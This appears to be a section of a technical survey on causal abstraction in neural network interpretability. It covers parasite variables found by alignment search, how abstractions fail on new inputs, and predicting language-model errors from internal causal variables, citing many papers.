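The gap is the shortest distance from any state to a steering threshold, and the reach is the farthest any state lies from zero along the steering direction. The spread is how much the discriminative value varies within a group, and the margin is how far each group keeps from zero. In the example, the gap is 2, the reach is 3 and the threshold is 1. If the spread is 0.1 and the margin 0.9, the left side is 20 and the right side about 2.2, so the condition holds easily. (The network's ordinary answers must also match H.)

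Rotations have to read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference into a large one. In the example, a swap at 45 degrees moves the verb coordinate only from −3 to −2, so the verb stays singular. But if the gender neuron ranged from −5 to 5, the same swap would move the verb coordinate to 2 and make the verb plural. A second theorem in the paper gives stricter conditions under which rotations also find parasites. These conditions require the groups to be farther apart than the states extend along the steering direction.

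Real models already represent gender, so they don't need an extra neuron. Sutter and colleagues searched for the absurd rule in several of them, using a rotation followed by a free linear map on only two coordinates. This method worked on held-out sentences in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the verb form that H predicts by about 17, compared with about 8 for standard DAS, which uses only a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, each method multiplied the odds by roughly 12, so even standard DAS found a strong effect for a rule the model doesn't follow.

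This case is unlikely to fool anyone. On ordinary runs, the models continue singular feminine subjects with singular verbs, so half of H's predictions for those runs are wrong. As the paper acknowledges, nobody would propose this H. A plausible H whose predictions for ordinary runs are all correct is a harder case.

### Carrying the one, or any other number

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time. The natural H has a carry variable, which is true when the units add up to 10 or more and adds 1 to the tens. If the base is 38 + 45 and the source is 12 + 21, copying the carry from the source into the base should change the answer from 83 to 73. Researchers proposed this variable in a 2025 interpretability benchmark but could not find it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues used the slightly more flexible map and got swaps that behaved as H predicts, but their further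 tests suggest the variable they found is a parasite.

They moved hidden states to points all over the plane of the two special coordinates and recorded how the model's answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Changing the answer by 10 in either direction required moving the hidden state at right angles to the line between the clusters. They repeated the test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, where there is good reason to think the model has a real variable. Singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

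Removing the plane from the model's activations lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. For comparison, holding P1 and P2 at zero in the thirteen-neuron network makes every left pair look like a match, so the network gets eight of the sixteen answers wrong. The evidence from Llama is good but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

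The most telling test kept the same carry distinction but required the map to add or subtract a different number, n, instead of 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, even though no sensible method of addition adds, for example, 7 when the units carry. Success with 10 is therefore little evidence for the carry variable, because the search would probably have succeeded even if the model had no such variable. The version with 10 could still be genuine, since a map might also be able to link a genuine carry variable to the wrong number.

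Testing with new vocabulary doesn't always expose parasites either. In another experiment, the model judged whether sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant" were positive or negative. Under the absurd H, entertainment is positive and food is negative, whatever the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues fitted the map with one set of words and tested it with another, and the swaps still multiplied the odds of H's answer by about 37. The test with new names had worked on the untrained Pythia model because that model had nothing general for a map to find. Here the model does distinguish food from entertainment, and the distinction carries over to new words, but it doesn't determine whether the model judges a sentence positive or negative.

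The definition of a parasite is weakest where it requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, because the paper defines this independence only informally. According to the paper, two directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated concepts, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one doesn't shift the boundary set by the other. A carry and a tens digit are related concepts, so the case against the carry variable has to rest on the tests. The tests don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it may store one nonlinearly.

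Parasites are a serious problem when comparing models. Suppose researchers find a carry variable in two language models, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 97%, so the models agree on at least 94% of the tested swaps. But if both variables are parasites, that agreement reflects how the researchers steered the models, and it gives no reason to expect the models to make the same mistakes when they add longer numbers.

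### Many explanations for one network

Even a genuine abstraction may not be the only one. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and co-authors showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it. Some of these abstractions are compatible. For example, the three-gate circuit and a simpler H that has B1 but leaves out B2 both abstract the thirteen-neuron network. It matters more when the algorithms conflict, like the two formulas for three pairs of objects.

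Two networks share an algorithm if at least one high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of both. All networks that solve a task share the algorithm whose only internal variable is the answer, but they may share no others. A useful claim therefore has to specify which algorithms the networks share and which plausible alternatives fail in both.

The same algorithm can also look different in two networks because they use different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which of these differences are harmless. They start from a representation whose coordinates are grouped into blocks, one for each variable of H. Any reversible change inside each block, with or without a reordering of the coordinates afterward, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, provided the researcher keeps track of which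 coordinates belong to which variable. No larger class of changes has this guarantee.

In their counterexample, one network stores two bits, x1 and x2, and H has a variable for each. Another network stores y1 = x1 XOR x2 (1 if the bits differ) and y2 = x2. This loses no information, but the intervention "set x1 to 0" becomes "copy y2 into y1", which doesn't set y1 to a fixed value. Computing H's first variable now takes both bits, so H's variables no longer correspond to separate parts of the network. A particular abstraction can happen to survive such mixing. If H depends only on whether two bits in a block differ, flipping both according to a bit from elsewhere leaves the abstraction intact.

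This gives a reason to reject the lookup table behind the triviality theorem, which writes the entire input into every coordinate. It also offers a standard for comparing networks. Identifiability theory studies when learning must recover the factors behind the data. Some of its results show that certain models recover whole blocks, leaving undetermined only the order of the blocks and the coordinates within each one. If two such models learn from the same data, their blocks correspond, and an intervention on a block in one model translates into an intervention on the matching block in the other. Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, and the interventions had approximately the intended effects.

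The experiment was small and used synthetic data. More importantly, the theorem takes the match between blocks and variables as given. It implies that a correct alignment survives a change of coordinates, but it can't be used to check whether the alignment was correct to begin with.

### Checks on a claim that two models share an algorithm

None of the errors above would survive every available check, but each would survive some of them.

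| Check, for each network | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ordinary answers with H's | The rule linking gender to verb number | The carry in addition |
| Run the same search on an untrained copy | Maps flexible enough to fit anything | Parasites that use directions learned in training |
| Test the map on new names or words | Maps that memorize particular inputs | The rule linking food to sentiment |
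| Run the same search for an absurd H, such as "add 7" | The carry in addition | Maps that happen to fail on that H |
| See where ordinary states lie in the aligned space | Separate directions for reading and steering | Structure outside the few dimensions examined |
| Remove the aligned part | Parts the network doesn't use | Parts for which the network has a backup |
| Fit rival algorithms | Maps that can't tell one algorithm from another | Rivals nobody has thought of |

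Researchers should also restrict the maps for both networks in the same way. If a rotation finds H in one network and only a RevNet finds it in the other, the second result is much weaker, and the pair provides little evidence about whether the networks work alike. A more demanding test would be to copy states from one network into the other. Researchers would use some of the inputs to fit a translation between the parts that represent B1, then use it to insert B1 from a run of the first network into a run of the second. If the second network responds as H predicts on inputs not used for the fitting, this shows more similarity between the networks than two separately fitted maps could.

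Passing all of this would be strong evidence that two networks share an algorithm on the tested domain, but it wouldn't show that they agree elsewhere. The outline and color networks would pass, and even testing them on new objects wouldn't tell them apart as long as each new outline came with its own color.

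## How an abstraction that held in testing fails on new inputs

A variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and Geiger and colleagues expect this to matter more as search methods become more powerful. Even if H is a genuine abstraction of a network on the tested domain, it can fail on other inputs in at least four ways. When it does, it may or may not also fail for a second network that shares it.

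### The early layers supply the wrong value

A network's early layers may encode an unfamiliar input incorrectly while the later layers still work as before, as in the variant that turned every code above 1 into 1. The same thing happens if we change the first layer of the thirteen-neuron equality network so that it outputs 0 for small differences. Each neuron now doubles its input difference and subtracts 1 before applying the ReLU, so P1 = ReLU(2(X1 − X2) − 1). On bits, a difference of 1 still gives 1 and a difference of 0 still gives 0, so every ordinary run and every swap gives the same result as before.

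For the input 0.4, 0, 1, 1, only the right pair matches, so the correct answer is "not alike". The original network outputs 0.4 − 0.396 = 0.004, which is correct. In the altered network, P1 receives 0.8 − 1, which ReLU turns into 0. The left pair therefore looks like a match, and the network incorrectly outputs "alike".

Two networks both fail on such an input if they misread it in the same way, perhaps because neither was trained on small differences. We can't use H to check whether they do, because H starts from the coded input. To find the error, researchers can run the new input as far as the aligned neurons and compare the value there with the one H assigns. (The next section describes attempts to predict language models' errors from such readings.) They can also try to correct the error by copying in values from a tested input. If we copy P1 and P2 from the tested input 1, 0, 1, 1 into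 the altered network's run, the output becomes 0.01, which is correct again, so the later layers did not cause the error.

### A constant background starts to vary

If a background variable never changes in the tested domain, swaps on H's variables don't change it either, so tests can't reveal its influence.

Suppose the equality network has a fifth input, X5, which is 0 if the objects appear on a white page and 1 if the page is gray. Every test uses white pages. In one network, X5 adds 0.5 to the output before the final ReLU, and in another it subtracts 0.5. The circuit is an exact abstraction of both on white pages, but on gray ones they behave like this:

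| Pairs | Correct answer | Network that adds 0.5 | Network that subtracts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | alike | not alike | alike |
| One matches | not alike | not alike | alike |
| Neither matches | alike | alike | alike |

The networks never fail on the same input, and they disagree on twelve of the sixteen. If X5 had the same weight in both, they would always fail together. Changing the page while keeping the objects fixed would expose the problem, as would copying X5 from a gray-page run into a white-page one. It is harder to know what to vary, because a prompt template holds many features of the text constant.

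Real models that solve the same task can be sensitive to different features of this kind. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences to complete in which one person gives something to another. For each prompt, they traced a separate circuit, meaning the components and connections involved. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes in wording. A different circuit can still give the right answer, so this doesn't show that either model fails. But a test set with only one name order and one wording wouldn't test either dependence. To look for failures, we'd have to vary the name order for GPT-2 and the wording for Pythia-160M.

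### States that the abstraction merged

An abstraction merges low-level states by giving them the same high-level value. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, spell out when this is legitimate. Under the abstract invariance condition, two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects at the high level. In symbols, if τ(v1) = τ(v2), then

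τ( f(v1, u) ) = τ( f(v2, u) )  for every u,

where f computes the variables downstream and u stands for influences from outside the model. Total cholesterol violates the condition. It adds together HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises.

The main example uses insurance. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% of the time under another, and an analyst groups both plans as "cheap". At one company, four out of five cheap plans are the first kind, so claims on cheap plans succeed 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. At another company the proportions are reversed, so 26% succeed. An analyst who had studied only the first company would have a rule about cheap plans that was accurate there but failed at the second, even though neither plan had changed.

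Xia and Bareinboim propose treating "cheap" as a mixture whose proportions depend on the company, which adds an arrow from company to claim in the causal diagram. In an experiment with colored digits, a model without the corresponding arrow never learned the right effect, while the error of a model with it shrank with more data. This fix requires knowing which variables violate the condition, which they acknowledge is hard to verify without the true model.

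In the equality networks, B1 merges every state in which the left pair mismatches, whatever the size of the difference. If both pairs mismatch, the original network goes wrong when the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller one. The −0.1 network goes wrong when the larger is more than 11/9 times the smaller. The correct answer to all three of these inputs is "alike":

| Input | Larger difference ÷ smaller | −0.99 network | −0.1 network |
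|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | alike | alike |
| 1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 10 | alike | not alike |
| 1, 0, 0.001, 0 | 1,000 | not alike | not alike |

Therefore, only one of the networks fails over a wide range of ratios, and both fail beyond that range. None of these inputs contains a number above 1, so keeping the codes small doesn't prevent the failure.

Swapping between inputs to which H assigns the same value tests for bad merging, because under H, the swap should have no effect. For example, copying P1 and P2 from a run on 1, 0, 1, 0 into a run on 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 replaces one mismatch with a larger one. This reverses the −0.1 network's answer but leaves the original network's answer unchanged.

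### Simplified models that match only in distribution

An early experiment measured what happens when a simplification discards details that hardly mattered in training. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). On test sets of 20,000 strings each, the models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They were perfect on bracket structures seen in training, nearly perfect on new structures, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

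The second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket by comparing internal vectors. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by either reducing them to a few dimensions or replacing each with the nearest of a few typical vectors. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training strings, put the simplified vectors back into the model and compared its predictions with the original model's.

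The four-dimensional simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar structures but deviated considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. An eight-dimensional version did poorly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer differences that the original needed on new strings.

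A third simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, used no training data. It was faithful on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. So a simplified model can make the original look worse or better at generalizing than it is.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions of these models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap. The largest effects came when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) cut agreement with the original model on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages.

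Each original and its simplified version are a pair of models that match in testing but diverge on new inputs. However, the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues made each simplified version by damaging a trained model, so we can't tell from these results how often two separately trained networks diverge.

### A separate rule takes over

The neuron T was an artificial example of a rule that is inactive in testing, since it was 0 on every bit input but reversed the answer on 2, 0, 2, 0. Language models provide a natural example in list tasks like the one about who filled the cup. The evidence that they find the relevant statement by its position was strong for lists of two or three statements.

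Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this positional rule on longer lists against two rivals. A lexical rule looks up the statement that contains the word in the question. A reflexive rule follows a pointer straight to the answer word. On an ordinary run all three rules give the same answer, so only an intervention can separate them. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The researchers copy the state at the last position from source to base, just before the model retrieves its answer:

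- If the state carries a position, "second", the model should answer "jam".
- If it carries the word "Ann", the model should answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to the source's answer, the model should answer "pie".

With 20 statements, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behavior in the middle, where the other two rules also affected the answer. For one model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored how closely the predicted distribution of answers after such swaps matched the actual one, with 1 meaning identical. An H that mixed all three rules scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer on the list as equally likely.

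The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Models that share the positional rule on short lists therefore seem to lose it in the same part of long ones. We have no reason to expect this of a rule like T, which may be present in only some networks. In both cases, we can test for the change by repeating swaps at the new length or in the new setting, using input pairs for which rival rules predict different answers. Measuring accuracy alone can fail to reveal the change, because a backup rule may keep the answers correct.

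### Circuits found on one set of prompts

Recent work has tested whether a circuit found on one set of prompts still explains the model on another. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, the fraction of the model's preference for the right answer that remains after they disable everything outside the circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The largest drop in faithfulness they highlight came from a list task like the one above. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about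 the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 86 one-way results are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. Some tasks were also stable, such as completing a repeated sequence, where all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

Using a broader set of prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the list task, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on lists. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on lists, and most of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the circuits found for each task alone. A high score on varied prompts can therefore come from a circuit that combines two mechanisms.

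Other results differ on how much a prompt's wording affects the circuit a model uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for subject-verb agreement in different templates. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models rate sentences and found that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, 74.9% of the connections overlapped after the rewording, compared with 65–70% between two halves of the original data. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes measuring how circuits change across randomly chosen subtasks, such as problems of different lengths.

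H can still hold when the circuit changes, because different components can carry out the same algorithm. These studies show that a list of components often doesn't carry over to new prompts. To find out whether the algorithm does, researchers would have to repeat the swaps on the new prompts.

### Internal states that no input produces

Conversely, a test can indicate behavior that the model never shows. An example is GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". According to the accepted account, the circuit finds the names, discards any that are repeated (here "Tom") and outputs the remaining name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) made this algorithm fail by adding text such as "Anna was happy", so that both names were repeated. They also tried prompts with a third mention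 of the correct name.

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts where it should have failed. Its faithfulness rose from 0.895 on the original prompts to 1.285 when the correct name appeared twice and 2.586 when it appeared three times. The test method caused this increase. To isolate the circuit, researchers replaced the activations on all other paths with averages, which hid the repetition of the correct name, "Anna", from the components that detect repeated names. Those components detected only the repetition of "Tom", so the circuit chose "Anna". The full model receives both repetitions and doesn't choose the name this way.

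Swaps can cause a similar problem, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network stores two variables as coordinates a and b, and real inputs only produce points within a circle of radius 1. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1), copying a from source to base gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that some swap of this kind leaves the region real inputs produce unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Now add a later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5). Within the circle, a + b is never more than about 1.41, so the neuron always outputs 0. After the swap it outputs 0.5, and, as in the subspace illusion, this could produce the answer that H predicts.

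Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), produce unnatural states in practice. These states are often harmless, but not when they activate a hidden pathway that real inputs never use, like the extra neuron. The effect may also appear only in certain contexts. In one of their examples, an intervention makes the network give the expected answer in some contexts but a third answer in others, even though those contexts alone would not produce that third answer.

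So two networks could both reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the wrong reasons, as with parasite features. A failed swap is just as hard to interpret if it put the network in a state that no input could produce.

One partial remedy is to penalize DAS when a swap produces a state far from natural states with the same values of H's variables. In small synthetic tests, Grant and colleagues found that alignments learned from this penalty worked better on classes of input not used to learn them. Across their runs, alignments that produced less natural states in training also tended to have lower IIA on the new classes.

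However, a swap's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which interventions depended on them. In a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying the successes that came through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. DAS also tended to use the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through them.

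Liu and Chen had more success examining downstream neurons. They held each one within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer remained. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

The test was also applied to models with nothing planted in them. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject-verb agreement with a form of DAS barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real variable. In all of these models, the test could have missed hidden pathways that show up only in combinations of neurons.

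## Predicting a model's errors on new inputs from its causal variables

A network often gives a wrong answer on an input where its abstraction fails. If researchers could see in the network's internal state that a variable of H was missing or garbled, they could flag the answer as a likely error without knowing the right one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the most direct test of whether a known abstraction helps outside the tested domain. They reasoned that a model that reliably solves a task probably has a systematic method, and that if it uses the same method on an unfamiliar input, its answer is probably right.

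### Five tasks, each changed in two ways

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took H for each task from earlier research. They then changed parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price is between two bounds | Lira signs replace dollar signs | 96%, 91% |
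| | Typos | 96%, 80% |
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | 98%, 83% |
| | Reworded question | 98%, 71% |
| Name the country a city is in | Template in another language | 90%, 86% |
| | Worked examples all from one country | 90%, 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labeled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 65%, 60% |
| | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65%, 55% |
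| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages to identify | 97%, 96% |
| | Reworded question | 97%, 92% |

Earlier researchers had worked out the mechanism for the price and name tasks in some detail, but only part of it for the other three. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, H covers little more than choosing an option by its position.

### Checking a price in lira

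In the price task, H has two variables, P and Q. P is true if the item costs more than the lower bound, and Q is true if it costs less than the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate P and Q in the model, using ordinary dollar prompts that it answered correctly.

Suppose the model now reads a prompt about an item costing 7.50 lira, with bounds of 5 and 10 lira, and answers "yes". Counterfactual simulation, their main method, checks that answer as follows:

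1. If the model followed H, "yes" means that P and Q were both true in the lira run.
2. Take a dollar prompt where only P is false, such as one about a $2 item with bounds of $5 and $10. The model correctly answers "no".
3. Copy P's state from the lira run into the dollar run. H predicts that the answer will change to "yes".
4. Do the same for Q, with a dollar prompt where only Q is false, such as one about a $12 item.
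5. Repeat with other dollar prompts and record how often the answer changes as predicted.

If the model answers "no" to the lira prompt, the researchers start from dollar prompts where P and Q are both true and see whether copying either variable turns the answer to "no". (The model seems to skip Q when P is false, so a "no" may not reveal Q's value.)

For one variable V, the score of a new input x is

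score(x) = (1/k) × Σ 1[ τ_out( N(bᵢ; V ← x) ) = H(bᵢ; V = v) ],

where b₁ to b_k are tested base inputs and v is the value that V must have had if the model's answer to x came from H. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with x as the source every time. Each base supplies a different background, so x gets a high score only if its state for V works in many backgrounds.

Value probing needs no swaps, so it takes less computation. Researchers train a linear classifier to read V's value from the aligned directions, again on inputs the model got right. A new input's score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value, so a state halfway between "true" and "false" scores about 50%. Huang and colleagues also hoped to detect states far outside the usual range, but a two-class linear classifier becomes more confident as a state moves away from the boundary, so it can give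 such states a high score.

Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are hard to collect when a model rarely errs.

### Ten results

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

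The rival methods were of two kinds. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own output, measured either on the first tokens (words or pieces of words) or on the tokens that state the answer. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained to separate the internal states behind right and wrong answers. These are six of the ten results, including both of the cases where counterfactual simulation lost:

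| Change | First-token confidence | Answer-token confidence | Correctness probe, last token of prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira signs | 0.631 | 0.544 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Examples from one country | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Extra option | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
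| New option labels | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Longer passages | 0.626 | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. It averaged 0.862, against 0.723 for first-token confidence, the 13.84-point gain that Huang and colleagues report. Some of the wins were small. On the reworded Harry Potter question, it scored 0.772 against 0.739 for first-token confidence, a gap smaller than the variation between data splits.

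Answer-token confidence clearly beat it on longer passages but scored 0.491 on the reworded version of the same task. A user would therefore have had to know whether the new inputs would be longer or reworded before relying on confidence.

The correctness probe shows most clearly why a method needs testing on new inputs. On ordinary dollar prompts it scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the change to lira it fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Part of the difference comes from the probe's location. Over the ten changes, probes averaged 0.71 at the last token of the prompt and 0.78 at the location of H's variables. Value probing averaged only 0.75, so locating the variable doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

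The size of the change mattered too. In the city task, the prompt began with two worked examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and first-token confidence predicted its errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The score for predicting errors from first-token confidence fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

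There is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' strong claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that classified strings of brackets by an ambiguous rule. They could predict the models' behavior on new kinds of string from attention patterns alone, without intervening on them.

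### Errors that pass the check

A model can compute a variable clearly and still give it the wrong value. For example, on the input 0.4, 0, 1, 1, the altered equality network that ignores small differences treats the left pair as a match and wrongly answers "alike". If we copy P1 and P2 from that run into a run on 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer changes from "not alike" to "alike", as H predicts for a left pair that matches. Every such swap agrees with the network's answer, so counterfactual simulation gives this error a perfect score.

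Huang and colleagues also allow researchers to work out V's value from the new input instead of from the model's answer. That would expose the error here, since H assigns "mismatch" to the left pair. But anyone who can run H on the new input already has the right answer and doesn't need the swaps. The method is most useful where H describes how the model reaches an answer but can't supply the answer itself. The exam questions are such a case, and the method's advantage on them was small or absent.

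The balanced test sets also make the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a cutoff flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In a balanced set, where half the answers are wrong, four out of five flagged answers are real errors. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model is wrong 4% of the time, so in 1,000 answers the cutoff would flag about 32 errors and 192 correct answers, or one real error in every seven flags. The cutoff may still be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check first.

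### When a higher IIA stops helping

Huang and colleagues also compared many candidate locations for a variable. On ordinary inputs, locations with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors on changed prompts poorly, probably because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two locations have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts errors.

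The clearest follow-up is *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* by Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026). They had two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge in one word whether each was correct. Their H had one internal variable, the verdict. They located this variable using programs in one language, then used it to predict mistaken verdicts on programs in another.

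For Qwen3-Coder, both causal methods averaged 0.728 after the change of language. A correctness probe on the full internal state averaged 0.668 and confidence 0.643. The causal methods' advantage disappeared in other settings:

- For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best rival.
- When Campos and colleagues moved from programming puzzles to practical coding tasks, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, worse than guessing.
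- Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder after the change of language. The causal methods' overall lead therefore came mainly from recognizing problems on which the model judges badly, and not from catching particular bad verdicts.

Campos and colleagues also compared the learned directions with random ones. In Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions predicted errors better at every layer tested, including layers with an IIA of 0.95. In gpt-oss, at layers with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95, the learned directions scored 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random. They did better at two earlier layers where IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64.

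Swaps on the same variable succeeded almost equally often in the two models, but at those layers the variable helped predict errors in a new programming language in only one of them. The only variable in this H is the answer, and a richer shared algorithm might carry over better. Still, the result is a direct reason not to treat two high IIA scores as evidence that the two models' variables will be equally informative on new inputs.

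### One adding mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

A single mechanism may also serve several kinds of input, which would give researchers a reason to generalize from one kind to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* traces such a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It doesn't count around a twelve-month cycle. It uses the same addition step for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

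The strongest evidence comes from swaps between tasks. When the researchers copied the state for the sum, 14, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the state from month questions into plain sums produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

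The researchers traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting the layer's other neurons of that type to zero left accuracy at 86%. The 28 included all the neurons that mattered for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that mattered for hours. Damage to the 28 should therefore affect all four tasks. A separate abstraction for each task wouldn't support that prediction.

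The model converts the sum to a month in a separate final step, where it often fails. For the question of which month is twenty months after October, the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the model got month questions wrong, swaps into plain sums still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, about the same rate as for month questions overall. The sum therefore seems to be a weak predictor of whether the model's answer is right, as Huang and colleagues found for early-layer variables. Counterfactual simulation might not help either. If the later layers turn 30 into the same wrong month in every run, copying the sum into other month questions will reproduce the error, and the wrong answer will get a high score.

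These results come from one model and from questions that add forward in time. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports another case of reuse. The directions that determine which context in a text a model reads from transfer between types of context. The paper used random directions as a control.

### Finding a failure after running the input

Counterfactual simulation needs the model's internal state on the new input, and usually its answer too. It can therefore show that an abstraction has failed on a lira prompt only after the model has processed that prompt. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that read properties of the current run and its goal of predicting future runs.

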